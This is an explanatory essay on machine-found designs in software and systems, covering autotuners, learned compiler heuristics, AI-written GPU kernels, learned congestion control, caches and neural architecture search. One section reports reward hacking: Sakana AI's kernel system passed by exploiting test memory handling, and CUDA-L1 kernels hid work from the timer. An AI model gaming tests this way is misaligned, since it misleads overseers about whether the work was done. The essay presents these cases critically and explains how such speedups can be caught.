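An autotuner usually keeps the algorithm that people chose and adjusts the numbers in it. ATLAS, an early autotuned library for matrix arithmetic, multiplies large matrices in square blocks, because the processor can reuse a block many times while it stays in fast cache memory. Three blocks of b × b numbers, at eight bytes each, fit in a cache of M bytes if

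24b² ≤ M

A cache of 32 kilobytes therefore allows blocks of up to 36 × 36. The best size on a real machine may differ, because it also depends on how the cache replaces old data and how many registers the processor has. So during installation, ATLAS generates versions with different block sizes and loop arrangements, times them, and keeps the fastest.

ATLAS produces ordinary code with a familiar structure. A programmer can follow what it computes and predict that very large blocks will overflow the cache and slow it down, but may not know why a block size of 40 beat 36. Unlike in a neural network, only a few constants are hard to explain, and even those can be partly explained. In 2003, Kamen Yotov and colleagues replaced ATLAS's search with formulas based on a machine's cache, registers and instruction delays, and got code of comparable speed on the machines they tried.

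Tensor compilers, which translate neural networks into fast code for particular hardware, have far more choices to make. In TVM, an open-source example, people or software specify what to compute, and a separate schedule sets the order of the loops, the size of the blocks and which parts run in parallel. There are too many schedules to time each one, so TVM's tuner, AutoTVM, trains a model to predict their speed and times only the promising ones. The model may be opaque, but it isn't part of the finished program, which consists of loops and constants that users can read. However, such models need a lot of training data and often predict poorly on new hardware.

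For many teams, the alternative to autotuning is more work by hand. Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) describes hand-tuned code for graphics processors as expensive to write and maintain, and hard to keep up to date as models and hardware change. A team with an autotuner can run it again on the new machine.

### A neural network inside a compiler

Google's MLGO project put neural networks inside LLVM to make some of the compiler's decisions. One is whether to inline a function, which means copying its instructions into a place that calls it. This removes the call and may reveal other code that the compiler can delete, but each copy takes up space. Finding the best combination of choices for a large program is impractical, so LLVM relies on a hand-written rule. MLGO's network replaces that rule when the aim is a small program. It takes measurements such as how many places use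 the function and outputs yes or no.

Google reported in 2022 that its inlining network made programs 3% to 7% smaller. A second network decided which values to keep in the processor's registers, and Google said this let a set of large data-centre applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes inlining rules in readable C++. It also reports that Google's current inlining network made more than ten production programs 8.52% smaller on average. The two size figures aren't directly comparable, because the programs and the compiler had changed.

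People can trust the compiled program without understanding the network, because the compiler checks that inlining is legal before it runs the network. A bad inlining choice can make the program larger or slower but can't change what it computes. Maintenance is a bigger problem because, as Chen and colleagues point out, adding a neural network to another part of the compiler or adapting one to a new objective can take a lot of time and money.

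### Machine-written kernels for AI chips

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor or other AI chip. Large language models can now write them. A common test, KernelBench, has 250 tasks, and the usual baseline is PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework with its own library of kernels. The Decoder's *AI-generated CUDA kernels outperform PyTorch in several GPU-heavy machine learning benchmarks* describes work at Stanford in which some machine-written kernels ran significantly faster than PyTorch's. The Stanford team acknowledged that using 32-bit numbers may have helped, because developers now put more effort into optimising for 16-bit numbers.

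In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI reports that machine-written code for its Jalapeño chip ran selected parts of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing code by human experts. These parts handle attention, which relates each word to the others, and "mixture of experts", which sends each word through only some of the network. OpenAI says the figures don't apply to the whole model, and it hasn't said what share of the running time these parts take. If they took half, a speedup of 1.8 times would make the whole model about 1.29 times as fast.

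The human code was also new. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the first working chips arrived in May 2026, and OpenAI published its results in August. The experts may have started earlier with simulators, but they hadn't had years to improve their code, as Nvidia's programmers have had with its chips. The speedup of 1.5 to 1.8 times may therefore be due as much to the early state of the human code as to the machine's ability.

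SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark for AI hardware, watched some of the chip's tests in OpenAI's laboratory. It notes that it didn't run its full set of benchmarks and that OpenAI supplied all the numbers. It also found that models scored about as well on school mathematics problems on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips, which is some evidence that the software works correctly. None of this verifies the comparison with the experts' code.

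OpenAI hasn't said whether its engineers can explain the faster kernels either. Programmers must place data and schedule communication explicitly on this chip, and OpenAI says it chose this predictable structure to help both people and AI write code for it. A kernel's layout may therefore be readable even if nobody can say why it is the fastest. Tom's Hardware says a layout tuned for this chip may not be the best for its successors, so OpenAI will probably have to repeat the work. An explanation of one kernel would then be useful for only a few years, unless it gave engineers an idea they could reuse.

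### Speedups that came from a fault in the test

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's standard operations. Within days, outsiders found that one of the most impressive was slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the way the test code used memory, and so avoided the check for correct answers in a number of cases. This can happen, for example, when a test runs the trusted program first and then gives the candidate the same memory for its output. A candidate that does nothing leaves the right answer in place and finishes almost instantly.

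Faulty timing can have the same effect. In 2025, the developers of another system, CUDA-L1, found that 82 of its 250 kernels for KernelBench had moved work into a separate queue on the graphics processor. The timer measured only the main queue, so it stopped before the work was done. This produced an apparent average speedup of 18 times, which the developers discarded.

In both cases, the search optimized the score it was given, much as Layzell's evolved circuits scored well as oscillators by picking up radio signals. Better understanding of the code would have helped, because a programmer who tries to explain a hundredfold speedup soon notices that the kernel does no work. The size of the speedup was also a warning, because a kernel can't run faster than the chip can do the arithmetic and move the data. Comparing each result with that limit would expose many false speedups without anyone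 reading the code.

### Passing tests and proving equivalence

A search is especially good at finding wrong programs that pass an incomplete test. Ullrich and Hack searched for a routine to sort four numbers, testing candidates on only some of the 24 possible orders. One of the solvers they compared with A* search had failed to produce a program with the complete test. With the partial test it produced one in 23 minutes, but every program it found before they stopped it was wrong.

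Unlike most programs, a short sort can be proved correct by testing it on every ordering of its inputs. It only compares and moves numbers, so its behaviour depends on their order and not on their values. A program that correctly sorts 1, 2 and 3 from all six starting orders will sort any three numbers. Five numbers need 120 tests, which is still easy.

STOKE used tests during the search and left proof until the end because its emulator could run almost 500,000 tests a second, while its proof software could run fewer than 100 checks a second. When a candidate passed every test, the proof software checked whether it was equivalent to the original code, much as chip makers check circuits, and STOKE added any counterexample to the tests.

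The proof depended on simplifying assumptions. The software treated 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that always gives the same result for the same inputs. This is safe because it can make the software reject a correct program but not accept a wrong one. However, it is hard to see how the software could prove, without any other information about multiplication, that one multiplication does the work of four, as Schkufza and colleagues say it did for the OpenSSL routine. Another assumption, about how programs refer to a region of memory called the stack, could lead the software to accept a wrong program that violated it.

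Kernels for AI chips are harder to prove correct because their arithmetic is approximate. A computer that keeps about 16 digits calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from the original, so their answers differ slightly and they can't be proved exactly equivalent. Developers usually run a kernel on random inputs instead and accept small differences. They have to decide how large a difference is harmless, and a kernel that skips a small but necessary part of the calculation may still pass.

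## Learned congestion control and other components in live systems

Programmers can test a short sorting routine on every ordering of its inputs before anyone uses it, but they can't test a rule for how fast a computer sends data over the internet as thoroughly, because the rule's effect depends on the network and on every other sender. In 2013, a program called Remy generated such rules that beat the best human-written ones in simulation, and its developers could not say why. Researchers have since tested learned controllers on real networks and with real viewers, and some large services now run learned components.

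### How a sender chooses its rate

Computers send data in packets, and the receiver returns acknowledgements. If packets reach a router faster than its outgoing link can carry them, they wait in a queue, and when the queue is full the router drops them. *TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) gives the example of two people uploading videos over one 10 Mbps home connection. Their computers usually determine how the capacity is split, although neither has information about the link's speed or what the other is sending.

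Most senders limit the number of packets that are in flight and not yet acknowledged, which is called the congestion window. The smallest window that keeps a link busy is

window = link speed × shortest round-trip time

A 15 Mbps link with a round trip of 150 milliseconds can have 2.25 million bits in flight, or about 188 full-sized packets, without a queue forming. A larger window only lengthens the queue, which delays everyone sharing the link without increasing speed.

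The classic hand-written rule adds one packet to the window every round trip and halves the window when a packet goes missing. Cubic, the default in Linux, makes the window depend on the time t since the last loss:

W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max

Here W_max is the window at the last loss, K is the time Cubic takes to return to it, and C is a constant. The window grows quickly at first, levels off near W_max, and then grows faster again if no further loss occurs. BBR, which Google's engineers wrote, instead estimates the link speed and the shortest round-trip time and aims for the window in the first formula.

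An engineer can follow any of these rules for one sender, but Winstein and Balakrishnan say that a group of machines running Cubic is hard to characterise and can even be unstable. Balakrishnan told MIT News that people can think about one or two connections and design around those. People therefore only partly understand the human-designed rules that serve as the baseline in this field.

### Remy's tables of rules

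Remy needs a person to describe the networks a protocol may meet, when users start and stop sending, and what the protocol should achieve. For its general-purpose protocols, Winstein and Balakrishnan specified up to 16 senders, link speeds of 10 to 20 Mbps and round trips of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The objective added up, over all senders,

log(throughput) − δ log(delay)

where δ sets the importance of delay. The logarithm encourages sharing, because halving one sender's throughput is worthwhile only if it more than doubles another's.

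Each sender keeps three numbers: the average gap between arriving acknowledgements, the average gap between the sending times of the packets they acknowledge, and the ratio of the latest round trip to the shortest one so far. A rule covers a box-shaped region of these three numbers. When an acknowledgement arrives, the sender finds the matching rule and sets

new window = m × old window + b

while leaving at least r milliseconds between packets. Each rule has its own m, b and r.

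The search starts with a table containing a single rule that covers every situation. It simulates at least 16 sample networks for 100 seconds each, with every sender using the same table, and tries about 100 changes to the action of the most-used rule. It keeps the best change and repeats until no change helps. From time to time it splits the most-used rule into eight rules that each cover a smaller range of situations, so the table becomes most detailed for the situations senders encounter most often. Each general-purpose protocol took a few hours to generate on large servers and ended up with between 162 and 204 rules.

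When eight senders shared a simulated 15 Mbps link, one of these protocols had 1.7 times Cubic's median throughput and less than a third of its queueing delay. It also had 1.4 times the throughput of XCP, which gets help from routers. On recorded speeds from Verizon's mobile network, with four senders, its lead over Cubic was smaller. It had 1.2 times Cubic's throughput, and Cubic had 1.7 times its delay. Vegas, an older hand-written protocol, had less than half of the Remy protocol's delay there, but also less than half its throughput. Winstein and Balakrishnan ran each scenario at least 128 times and tested in a different simulator from the one Remy used for training, so the results are unlikely to be due to luck or one simulator's quirks.

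Winstein and Balakrishnan write of Remy's protocols that "we do not yet understand clearly why they work". They suspect that it helps to combine a window with control over the gaps between packets, but had not traced the rules to find out. They also tried and failed to write a better protocol by hand, though they don't say how long they tried or how close they came. Their failure is some evidence that limiting a protocol to rules people understand hurts performance here. The comparisons also predate BBR, which spaces out its packets and measures how fast data gets through instead of waiting for losses. Among protocols people understand, BBR would be a better comparison than Cubic, so Remy's lead over Cubic probably overstates the loss in performance.

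### When the real network differs from the assumed one

One Remy protocol assumed a link of exactly 15 Mbps. It did best at that speed, but its performance dropped quickly at higher or lower speeds. In 2014, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues varied such assumptions one at a time in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* to see which ones mattered.

Designing a protocol for a wide range of link speeds reduced its throughput only slightly. Between 22 and 44 Mbps, a protocol designed for 1 to 1,000 Mbps came within 3% of the throughput of one designed for just that narrower range, although its queueing delay was 46% higher. Leaving out part of the network's layout reduced throughput more. When data had to pass through two slow links, a protocol designed for only one had throughput 17% lower than that of a protocol designed for both, but still about seven times Cubic's.

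A protocol designed for a round-trip time of exactly 150 milliseconds worked well from 50 to 250 milliseconds but very badly below 50. Widening the design range slightly, to 145 to 155 milliseconds, gave good performance from 1 to 300. Someone who understood the first protocol's table might have predicted its weakness, but the researchers lacked that understanding and found it by testing every value.

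Wrong assumptions about the other senders mattered much more. A protocol designed for one or two senders caused long queues or repeated packet losses when 100 shared the link. Another, designed on the assumption that every sender would use it, lost throughput to ordinary TCP traffic, which is more aggressive. When Remy's training included TCP competitors, the resulting protocol got its fair share and 36% more throughput against them. But when no TCP traffic was present, its longer queues more than doubled the delay.

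Sivaraman and colleagues also compared a Remy protocol with an imaginary one that has complete information about the network and always sends at the ideal rate. On a simple link with two senders, Remy came within 5% of the ideal protocol's throughput and 10% of its delay, so no other design, understandable or not, could have done much better there. All these tests were simulations, and they didn't establish whether one protocol could handle every kind of variation at once. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Transport Layer Protocols* (2018) still lists the need for extensive prior knowledge of the network as a limitation of the improved Remy protocols.

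### What PCC, Aurora and Orca learn

Later systems gave learning different amounts of the job.

| System | What learning sets | When it learns | What people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remy | The whole table of rules | Before use, in simulation | The signals, the form of a rule and the recovery of lost packets |
| PCC | The current sending rate | During each connection | The score and the method of trying new rates |
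| Aurora | A neural network that raises or lowers the rate | Before use, in simulation | The signals, the reward and the recovery of lost packets |
| Orca | A neural network that rescales Cubic's window | Before use | Cubic, which still responds to every acknowledgement and loss |

PCC sends slightly faster for a moment, then slightly slower, and moves towards whichever rate scored better. Its second version, Vivace, uses the score

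u = xᵗ − b·x·(rate of change of round-trip time) − c·x·(loss rate)

where x is the sending rate and t, b and c are fixed constants, with t below 1. An engineer can explain this method in a sentence, so PCC is a learning system without being a very illegible one.

Aurora uses a neural network to decide how fast to send data, based on a short history of delays and acknowledgements. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2018) compares it with Cubic on a link that switches between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds. According to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), Aurora used 93% of a varying link's capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than Cubic. *Fair-Aurora* also notes that BBR uses more capacity than Cubic without any training, so the capacity lost by using a rule people can understand must be less than 30 points.

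In Orca, Cubic adjusts the congestion window from moment to moment, and at intervals a neural network multiplies that window by a factor between a quarter and four. This range limits the effect of a single bad output, though repeated multiplication by four could still flood a link.

Outside tests have been less favourable. *CCLab* (2026) summarises a large evaluation by Giacomoni and colleagues, in which controllers trained by reinforcement learning took up spare capacity quickly but often shared it unfairly and did worse when conditions kept changing. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, extended this work by comparing learned controllers with human designs, and found the learned ones unstable outside their training conditions. *CCLab* objects that both evaluations could miss the worst cases because they used scenarios chosen in advance.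 KataGo's trouble with rings of stones also stayed hidden until researchers searched for weaknesses.

### The Pantheon test network

Real networks are harder to test on because they change between runs. *Pantheon* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a shared test network with machines on mobile and wired connections in countries including the United States, Brazil, Colombia, India and China. It ran about a dozen protocols in random order, usually for 30 seconds each, with ten runs per protocol on a wired path and three on a partly mobile one. The results went into a public archive.

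In more than a year of measurements, no protocol was best everywhere. On a mobile connection in Colombia, PCC reached at least 80% of the best throughput, but its delay was 20 times the lowest. On a mobile connection in California, it had the lowest delay but only 52% of the best throughput. Rankings also changed with the direction in which data was sent, and on one path they changed within two days. Mobile paths had only three runs per protocol, so some of this variation is probably chance, but the large differences are hard to explain by chance.

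Human designs also performed poorly on networks they weren't built for. Sprout, which one of the Pantheon's researchers had designed for American mobile networks, did well there but poorly on other paths.

PCC also shared capacity badly in some tests. When three PCC senders used the same path between Tokyo and Sydney, their throughputs were in the ratio 32:4:1, so one took 86% of the total. Yan and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict the fairness results in PCC's original paper.

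The Pantheon could also produce more realistic training conditions. Yan and colleagues imitated real network paths using just five settings, such as link speed and queue size. The protocols' throughput and delay on these imitations came within 17% of their real values on average. The team used the imitations to train Indigo, a small neural network that adjusts the window every ten milliseconds. They could work out the ideal window in an imitated network, so they trained Indigo to copy the decisions that led to it.

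On two real wired paths, no protocol beat Indigo on both throughput and delay. A version trained without the calibrated imitations did worse. Three Indigo senders also shared a path in India fairly. These were ten-run tests on a few paths, but they show that a controller people can't interpret can work on real networks and share them. According to Yan's thesis, the Pantheon helped other research groups publish four more algorithms.

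### A randomised trial with video viewers

The largest public trial of learned network software concerns video streaming. A streaming service cuts video into chunks of a few seconds, stores each chunk at several levels of quality, and uses software to choose which version to play. Choosing a file too large for the connection stalls the video, but always choosing small files makes the picture worse than it needs to be.

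In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested five ways of making this choice on Puffer, a free website they built to stream live American television. Puffer assigned each visit to a scheme at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main trial covered about eight months of 2019, with 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing. All five schemes ran over BBR.

| Scheme | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
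|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead with a neural network's forecasts | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead with an average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Looks at how much video is in reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Lets a neural network decide | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | Plans ahead more cautiously | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

BBA is an old, simple rule that researchers often use as an easy baseline. Pensieve, which was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, did not clearly beat it. Pensieve's stalling was within the margin of error of BBA's and its picture quality was worse, although the researchers could not change Pensieve to optimize the quality measure used here. They also retrained it on network speeds recorded by Puffer and got similar results.

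The uncertainty was larger than earlier studies had allowed for. Only 4% of streams stalled, so a few bad connections could shift the average. Even with more than two and a half years of viewing per scheme, the 95% confidence interval for time stalled was between ±13% and ±21% of the estimate. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of about that size from experiments lasting hours or days. A test at Facebook of a scheme like Pensieve covered 30 million streams and found no change in stalling beyond the noise.

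Fugu did better because its neural network only forecasts how long each possible chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planner then chooses among the chunks. Puffer records the actual arrival time a few seconds later, so ordinary viewing provides training data and a constant check on the forecasts. Fugu stalled about a third less than BBA, or roughly two seconds less per hour, with a slightly better picture. Fugu's viewers also watched for 5% to 9% longer on average, but all of the difference came from sessions of over three hours, and Yan and colleagues can't explain it.

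The Puffer researchers also came close to measuring how much performance suffers when people can read the forecaster. They replaced Fugu's neural network with linear regression, which is much easier to read, and trained it the same way. Over 448 days of viewing, the linear version stalled 2.5 times as much. Fugu stalled for about five seconds an hour in the main trial, so at that rate the linear version would stall for about 12. The researchers mention this result only briefly and don't publish the data, and linear regression may not be the best legible forecaster. BBA, which makes no forecasts, stalled only about one and a half times as much as Fugu in the main trial, so a viewer would see less stalling with a simple rule than with a poor forecast.

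Puffer is an imperfect guide to commercial services because it recruited viewers through advertisements, paid some of them to take part, and supplied all the video from a single server at Stanford. But it ran a randomised trial on real viewers, which few tests of machine-found designs have done.

### What large operators run

Large operators can test a new protocol on a small part of their live traffic and use it more widely if it does well. People designed most of the protocols adopted this way. Linux uses Cubic by default, and by 2017 Google was using BBR for google.com and YouTube.

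No large operator appears to have announced that a neural network controls the sending rate of its ordinary internet traffic. In October 2025, Mazilu and colleagues wrote that learned congestion control was still in its early days and needed substantial research to produce solutions that operators could deploy. They would be unlikely to have written this if a major service were openly using learned congestion control. Operators don't publish everything they run, so private use is possible, and small experiments on live traffic are likely.

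### Learned database indexes

A database index finds a record from its key, such as a customer number. The usual structure, a B-tree, narrows the search step by step. In 2018, Tim Kraska and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed predicting the position instead. If N records are in order and F(k) is the fraction with keys no greater than k, then

position ≈ N × F(k)

A learned index approximates F with one or more small models. While building the index, the software records the largest error each model makes, and a lookup searches only that far on either side of the prediction. A bad model therefore slows the search but can't make it return the wrong record. Where the errors are too large, the design falls back on an ordinary B-tree.

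Kraska's group reported that learned indexes performed lookups up to 70% faster than a well-optimised B-tree, with about a tenth of the memory. Database researchers soon objected to the baseline. Thomas Neumann showed that a B-tree could compete if it estimated positions by interpolating between known keys. People can understand how this B-tree works, and they can understand many learned indexes too, since their models are often just straight lines fitted to stretches of the data.

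In 2020, a team at Google built a learned index into Bigtable, one of the company's main databases, and reported significantly faster reads and higher throughput. This shows that learned indexes can work in a large commercial system, but not how much of Google's data depends on them. New records are the main difficulty, because they shift the positions that the models learned. The software has to track the models' errors and refit the models when those errors grow.

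### YouTube's cache

A cache keeps popular files in fast memory, and when it is full, software must choose which file to remove. Google's HALP system makes this choice for the memory caches in YouTube's delivery network. A conventional rule proposes a few files to remove, and a small neural network picks the one that viewers seem least likely to request soon. The neural network learns continuously by checking which of two files viewers requested first.

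Google's engineers reported in 2023 that HALP had been in production since early 2022. It reduced the amount of requested data missing from the cache at peak times by an average of 9.1%, and used 1.8% more processor time. To monitor it, the engineers developed a way to separate its effect from ordinary swings in traffic, and measured both the average effect and how it varied across the delivery network. A bad choice can at worst make YouTube fetch a file from slower storage, and the conventional rule limits the neural network to a few reasonable candidates.

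The headline 9.1% gain is measured against the earlier rule. Google didn't say how close a better rule that people can understand could come, but in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) searched for cache rules written in ordinary code. A language model wrote 25 candidates per round for 20 rounds, starting each round from the best two so far. Each finished rule matched or beat 14 established methods on the same recorded requests the search used to score it.

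One of these rules gives a file 20 points for every past request, subtracts points for its age and size, and adds some back if the cache had recently removed it. A programmer can follow the rule easily but can't say why 20 points is better than 15. On other recordings from the same collection, it beat all the established methods 48% of the time, but on average it came second to GDSF, a rule that people wrote. These results don't cover YouTube's traffic, but they suggest that a neural network's lead over an old rule is a poor guide to how much performance a cache would lose by using a rule people can read.

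### Why adoption has been slow

Dwivedula and colleagues list several obstacles to neural controllers: opaque behaviour, complicated training and deployment, the time the neural network takes to run, and safety concerns. Other researchers add poor transfer to new computer networks and unfairness to other traffic. The trials make it possible to separate some of these problems.

Poor transfer is the best-supported problem, and it can also affect designs people understand. Pensieve and Fugu both contain neural networks, but only Fugu clearly beat the simple rule on Puffer. Sprout, which people designed and can explain, also did badly on networks it wasn't designed for. Training on data from the system where a design will run helps, but retraining Pensieve on Puffer's records didn't improve it. Giving the neural network a narrow task may matter as much.

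The overhead of a learned component depends on how often it has to run. Fugu's network takes up to about 0.3 milliseconds per chunk, which is negligible when a chunk lasts two seconds, but a sender on a 10 Gbps link could transmit 250 packets in that time. Congestion control also often runs inside the operating system's kernel, where code has to avoid the floating-point arithmetic that neural networks normally use. These obstacles would discourage an operator even if its engineers understood every weight. Orca and Indigo reduce the overhead by running their networks less often.

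Designs that people understand can also be unfair. PCC's method is easy to explain, yet one of its senders took 86% of a shared path. Vegas, which was written by hand, gives way to other traffic, so ordinary TCP crowds it out. Sivaraman and colleagues cite this as one reason few people adopted it. A new protocol has to share the network with old ones for years because nobody can switch the whole internet over at once.

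Illegibility alone hasn't kept learned software out of production. YouTube runs HALP, and Google uses neural networks inside its compiler. In both cases, a bad decision wastes some time or space, and engineers can measure the waste. But a bad congestion controller can slow down other people's traffic on networks its operator can't see. Winstein and Balakrishnan admitted that exhaustive testing was the only way they knew to predict how Remy's tables would handle unexpected inputs, and asked whether the tables might "break catastrophically". Illegibility probably matters most where failures can spread and testing can't cover all the conditions.

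Nobody has measured how much legibility alone affects operators' choices. The obvious experiment is to offer them the same controller in opaque and readable forms. *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022) turns learned controllers into formulas, but operators might prefer a formula only because it uses much less processor time than a neural network. Google's Borg rule is at least one case where an operator counted legibility as an advantage in itself.

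## Architecture search and chip placement under re-testing

Researchers also use search to design neural networks. In 2016, two researchers at Google reported that an automatic search had produced an image-recognition network slightly more accurate than a leading human design. By the end of 2019, three groups had re-tested later search methods and found that networks picked at random from the same candidates often did almost as well as the ones the methods selected.

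### What an architecture search decides

A neural network's architecture consists of how many layers it has, how wide each layer is, what operation each performs and which layers feed which. Training then sets the weights. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides automatic design into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the method can represent, the search strategy picks which of them to try, and the performance estimate scores each one tried.

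People normally design the search space and choose the training recipe for the winning network, including how long it trains and how the software crops or blanks out parts of the training images. A better space or recipe raises the final accuracy even if the search strategy contributes nothing.

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. For each layer, the controller chose the number and shape of the filters, which are small grids of weights that slide over the picture. The software built and trained each proposed network, then gave it a reward R that depended on its accuracy on pictures held back from training. It adjusted the controller's weights θ by

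θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log P(architecture; θ)

where P is the probability the controller gives to that architecture and b is a running average of earlier rewards. Architectures that beat the average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the controller tried 12,800 architectures using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) puts the time at two weeks, which would be about 31 years on a single GPU. The best architecture had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand and reached 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for DenseNet, a human design. The difference is nine pictures in a test set of 10,000. A newer DenseNet already had an error rate of 3.46% with about two thirds as many weights, although Zoph and Le point out that it used a space-saving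 operation their search left out.

They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of the time applied to each word in turn. Researchers score language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model has narrowed the next word down to, so lower is better. The searched cell reached 62.4, while the best earlier model had 66.0 and the best one using the LSTM, the standard human-designed cell, had 68.5. Within a year, other researchers had lowered the LSTM to 57.3 by training it better, an improvement of about 11 points, compared with the searched cell's original lead of about 6. The searched cell might have improved with the same treatment, so this doesn't prove that the LSTM is the better cell.

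### Re-tests against random choice

Zoph and Le's search took a lot of computation because it trained every candidate separately. Later methods avoid most of that work through weight sharing. They train one large network that contains every candidate as a path, and score each candidate using the weights on its path. DARTS, one of the best known, needed only about five days on a single GPU.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar kept DARTS's search space and final training but replaced its search with random choice. In their first method, they trained hundreds of random networks briefly, then repeatedly kept the best quarter and trained those for four times as long. In their second, they used weight sharing to score thousands of random networks.

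| Network | Average error on CIFAR-10 | Weights | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, as DARTS's developers ran it | 3.29% | 3.2 million | 4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.2 million | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 4.3 million | 9.7 |
| DARTS, re-run | 2.78% | 3.3 million | 10 |
| AmoebaNet-B, found by evolution | 2.55% | 2.8 million | 3,150 |
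| Shake-Shake, designed by people | 2.56% | 26.2 million | none |

In a comparison by DARTS's developers that used only 24 random networks, DARTS led random search by 0.53 percentage points. In the re-test it led by 0.07. The second figure slightly understates DARTS's advantage, because random search's 2.85% error was the best of six runs that averaged 2.92%, and its network was larger. On the language task, two runs of random search reached perplexities of 55.5 and 56.5, compared with 55.9 for DARTS.

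Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 architecture-search papers from leading conferences. Half came with search code, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared search methods with an even simpler baseline, a single architecture drawn at random. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls this random sampling, to distinguish it from random search, which tries many architectures and keeps the best. A search method ought to beat random sampling easily. Yu and colleagues ran four methods ten times each, with the same search space and final training. On the CIFAR-10 image task, the random architectures averaged 96.48% accuracy, the best method, NAO, averaged 96.86%, and one method did worse than random. On the language task,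 the random architectures beat both DARTS and NAO on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that no method significantly outperformed random sampling, but their statistical tests suggest that two methods did slightly better on the image task.

The broadest re-test was by Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. They compared eight methods with random sampling on five sets of pictures, again with the same space and training on both sides, and calculated

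relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched networks were worse on average than the random ones. Only one method beat random sampling on all five datasets. The largest gain was 2.87% and the largest loss was 3.44%. On CIFAR-10, where developers had tuned most of these methods, the best gain was 0.69 percentage points.

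The training recipe mattered much more than the choice of architecture. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures with ten different recipes, and accuracy rose by over three percentage points between the plainest and the most elaborate, though the elaborate one also made the networks wider. The best of the eight then reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result. They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, which all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. People had designed a space with hardly any bad networks, so a search could improve little on a random choice. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reverse many of the published rankings.

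Random search is still a strong baseline. According to the survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), it often matches or beats more structured methods on the same computing budget.

### Where searching did help

Search helps more when the candidates differ more. NASBench-101 is a collection of about 423,000 small architectures that researchers trained in advance, so anyone can look up each one's accuracy. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search through 2,000 of them averaged 93.66% accuracy, compared with 94.18% for the best available choice.

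Yu and colleagues used the same collection to find out why the searches did so badly. With weight sharing, ENAS had a 7% chance of beating random choice on the same budget, and NAO had a 62% chance. When the researchers gave both methods the true accuracies instead, the chances rose to 90% and 92%. The ranking from shared weights correlated only weakly with the true one, at 0.195, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At least in this collection, the fault was therefore in the scoring rather than the search strategies. Zoph and Le, who had trained every candidate separately, also beat random search in their control experiment. Another re-test, *To Share or Not To Share* (2020), found that weight sharing beat random search in an estimated 61% of runs in one setting.

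Searched networks have been most useful on phones, where a network has to be small and fast and its speed depends on details of the processor. Google's MnasNet search, published in 2018, timed candidates on a real phone and maximised

accuracy × (delay / target delay)^−0.07

Under this formula, a network that takes twice as long to run must be about 5% more accurate, in relative terms, to score as well. Google reported that the network its search found ran 1.8 times as fast as MobileNetV2, a hand-tuned network for phones, and was half a percentage point more accurate. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) made the random baseline tougher by accepting only random networks within a millisecond of the target delay. Search still did substantially better than this baseline on some large, realistic tasks. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation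 Architectures* (2019) reports that 20 networks from a trained controller reliably outscored 20 random ones at labelling the parts of a picture.

AmoebaNet is also evidence for search, since it matched Shake-Shake's accuracy with about a ninth as many weights. But part of that reduction probably comes from the efficient operations people put in such search spaces, because random networks from the DARTS space are also small and have an error rate of about 3%.

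### Simple families that caught up

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) looked for general rules that describe good networks, whereas most searches look for a single best network. They started with about 10^18 possible architectures, each with four stages that had their own depth, width and two other settings. They briefly trained 500 random architectures and recorded the distribution of errors. Then they restricted the architectures with a rule, trained another 500 from the restricted set and compared the two distributions. Each batch of 500 took about as much computing as five ordinary training runs.

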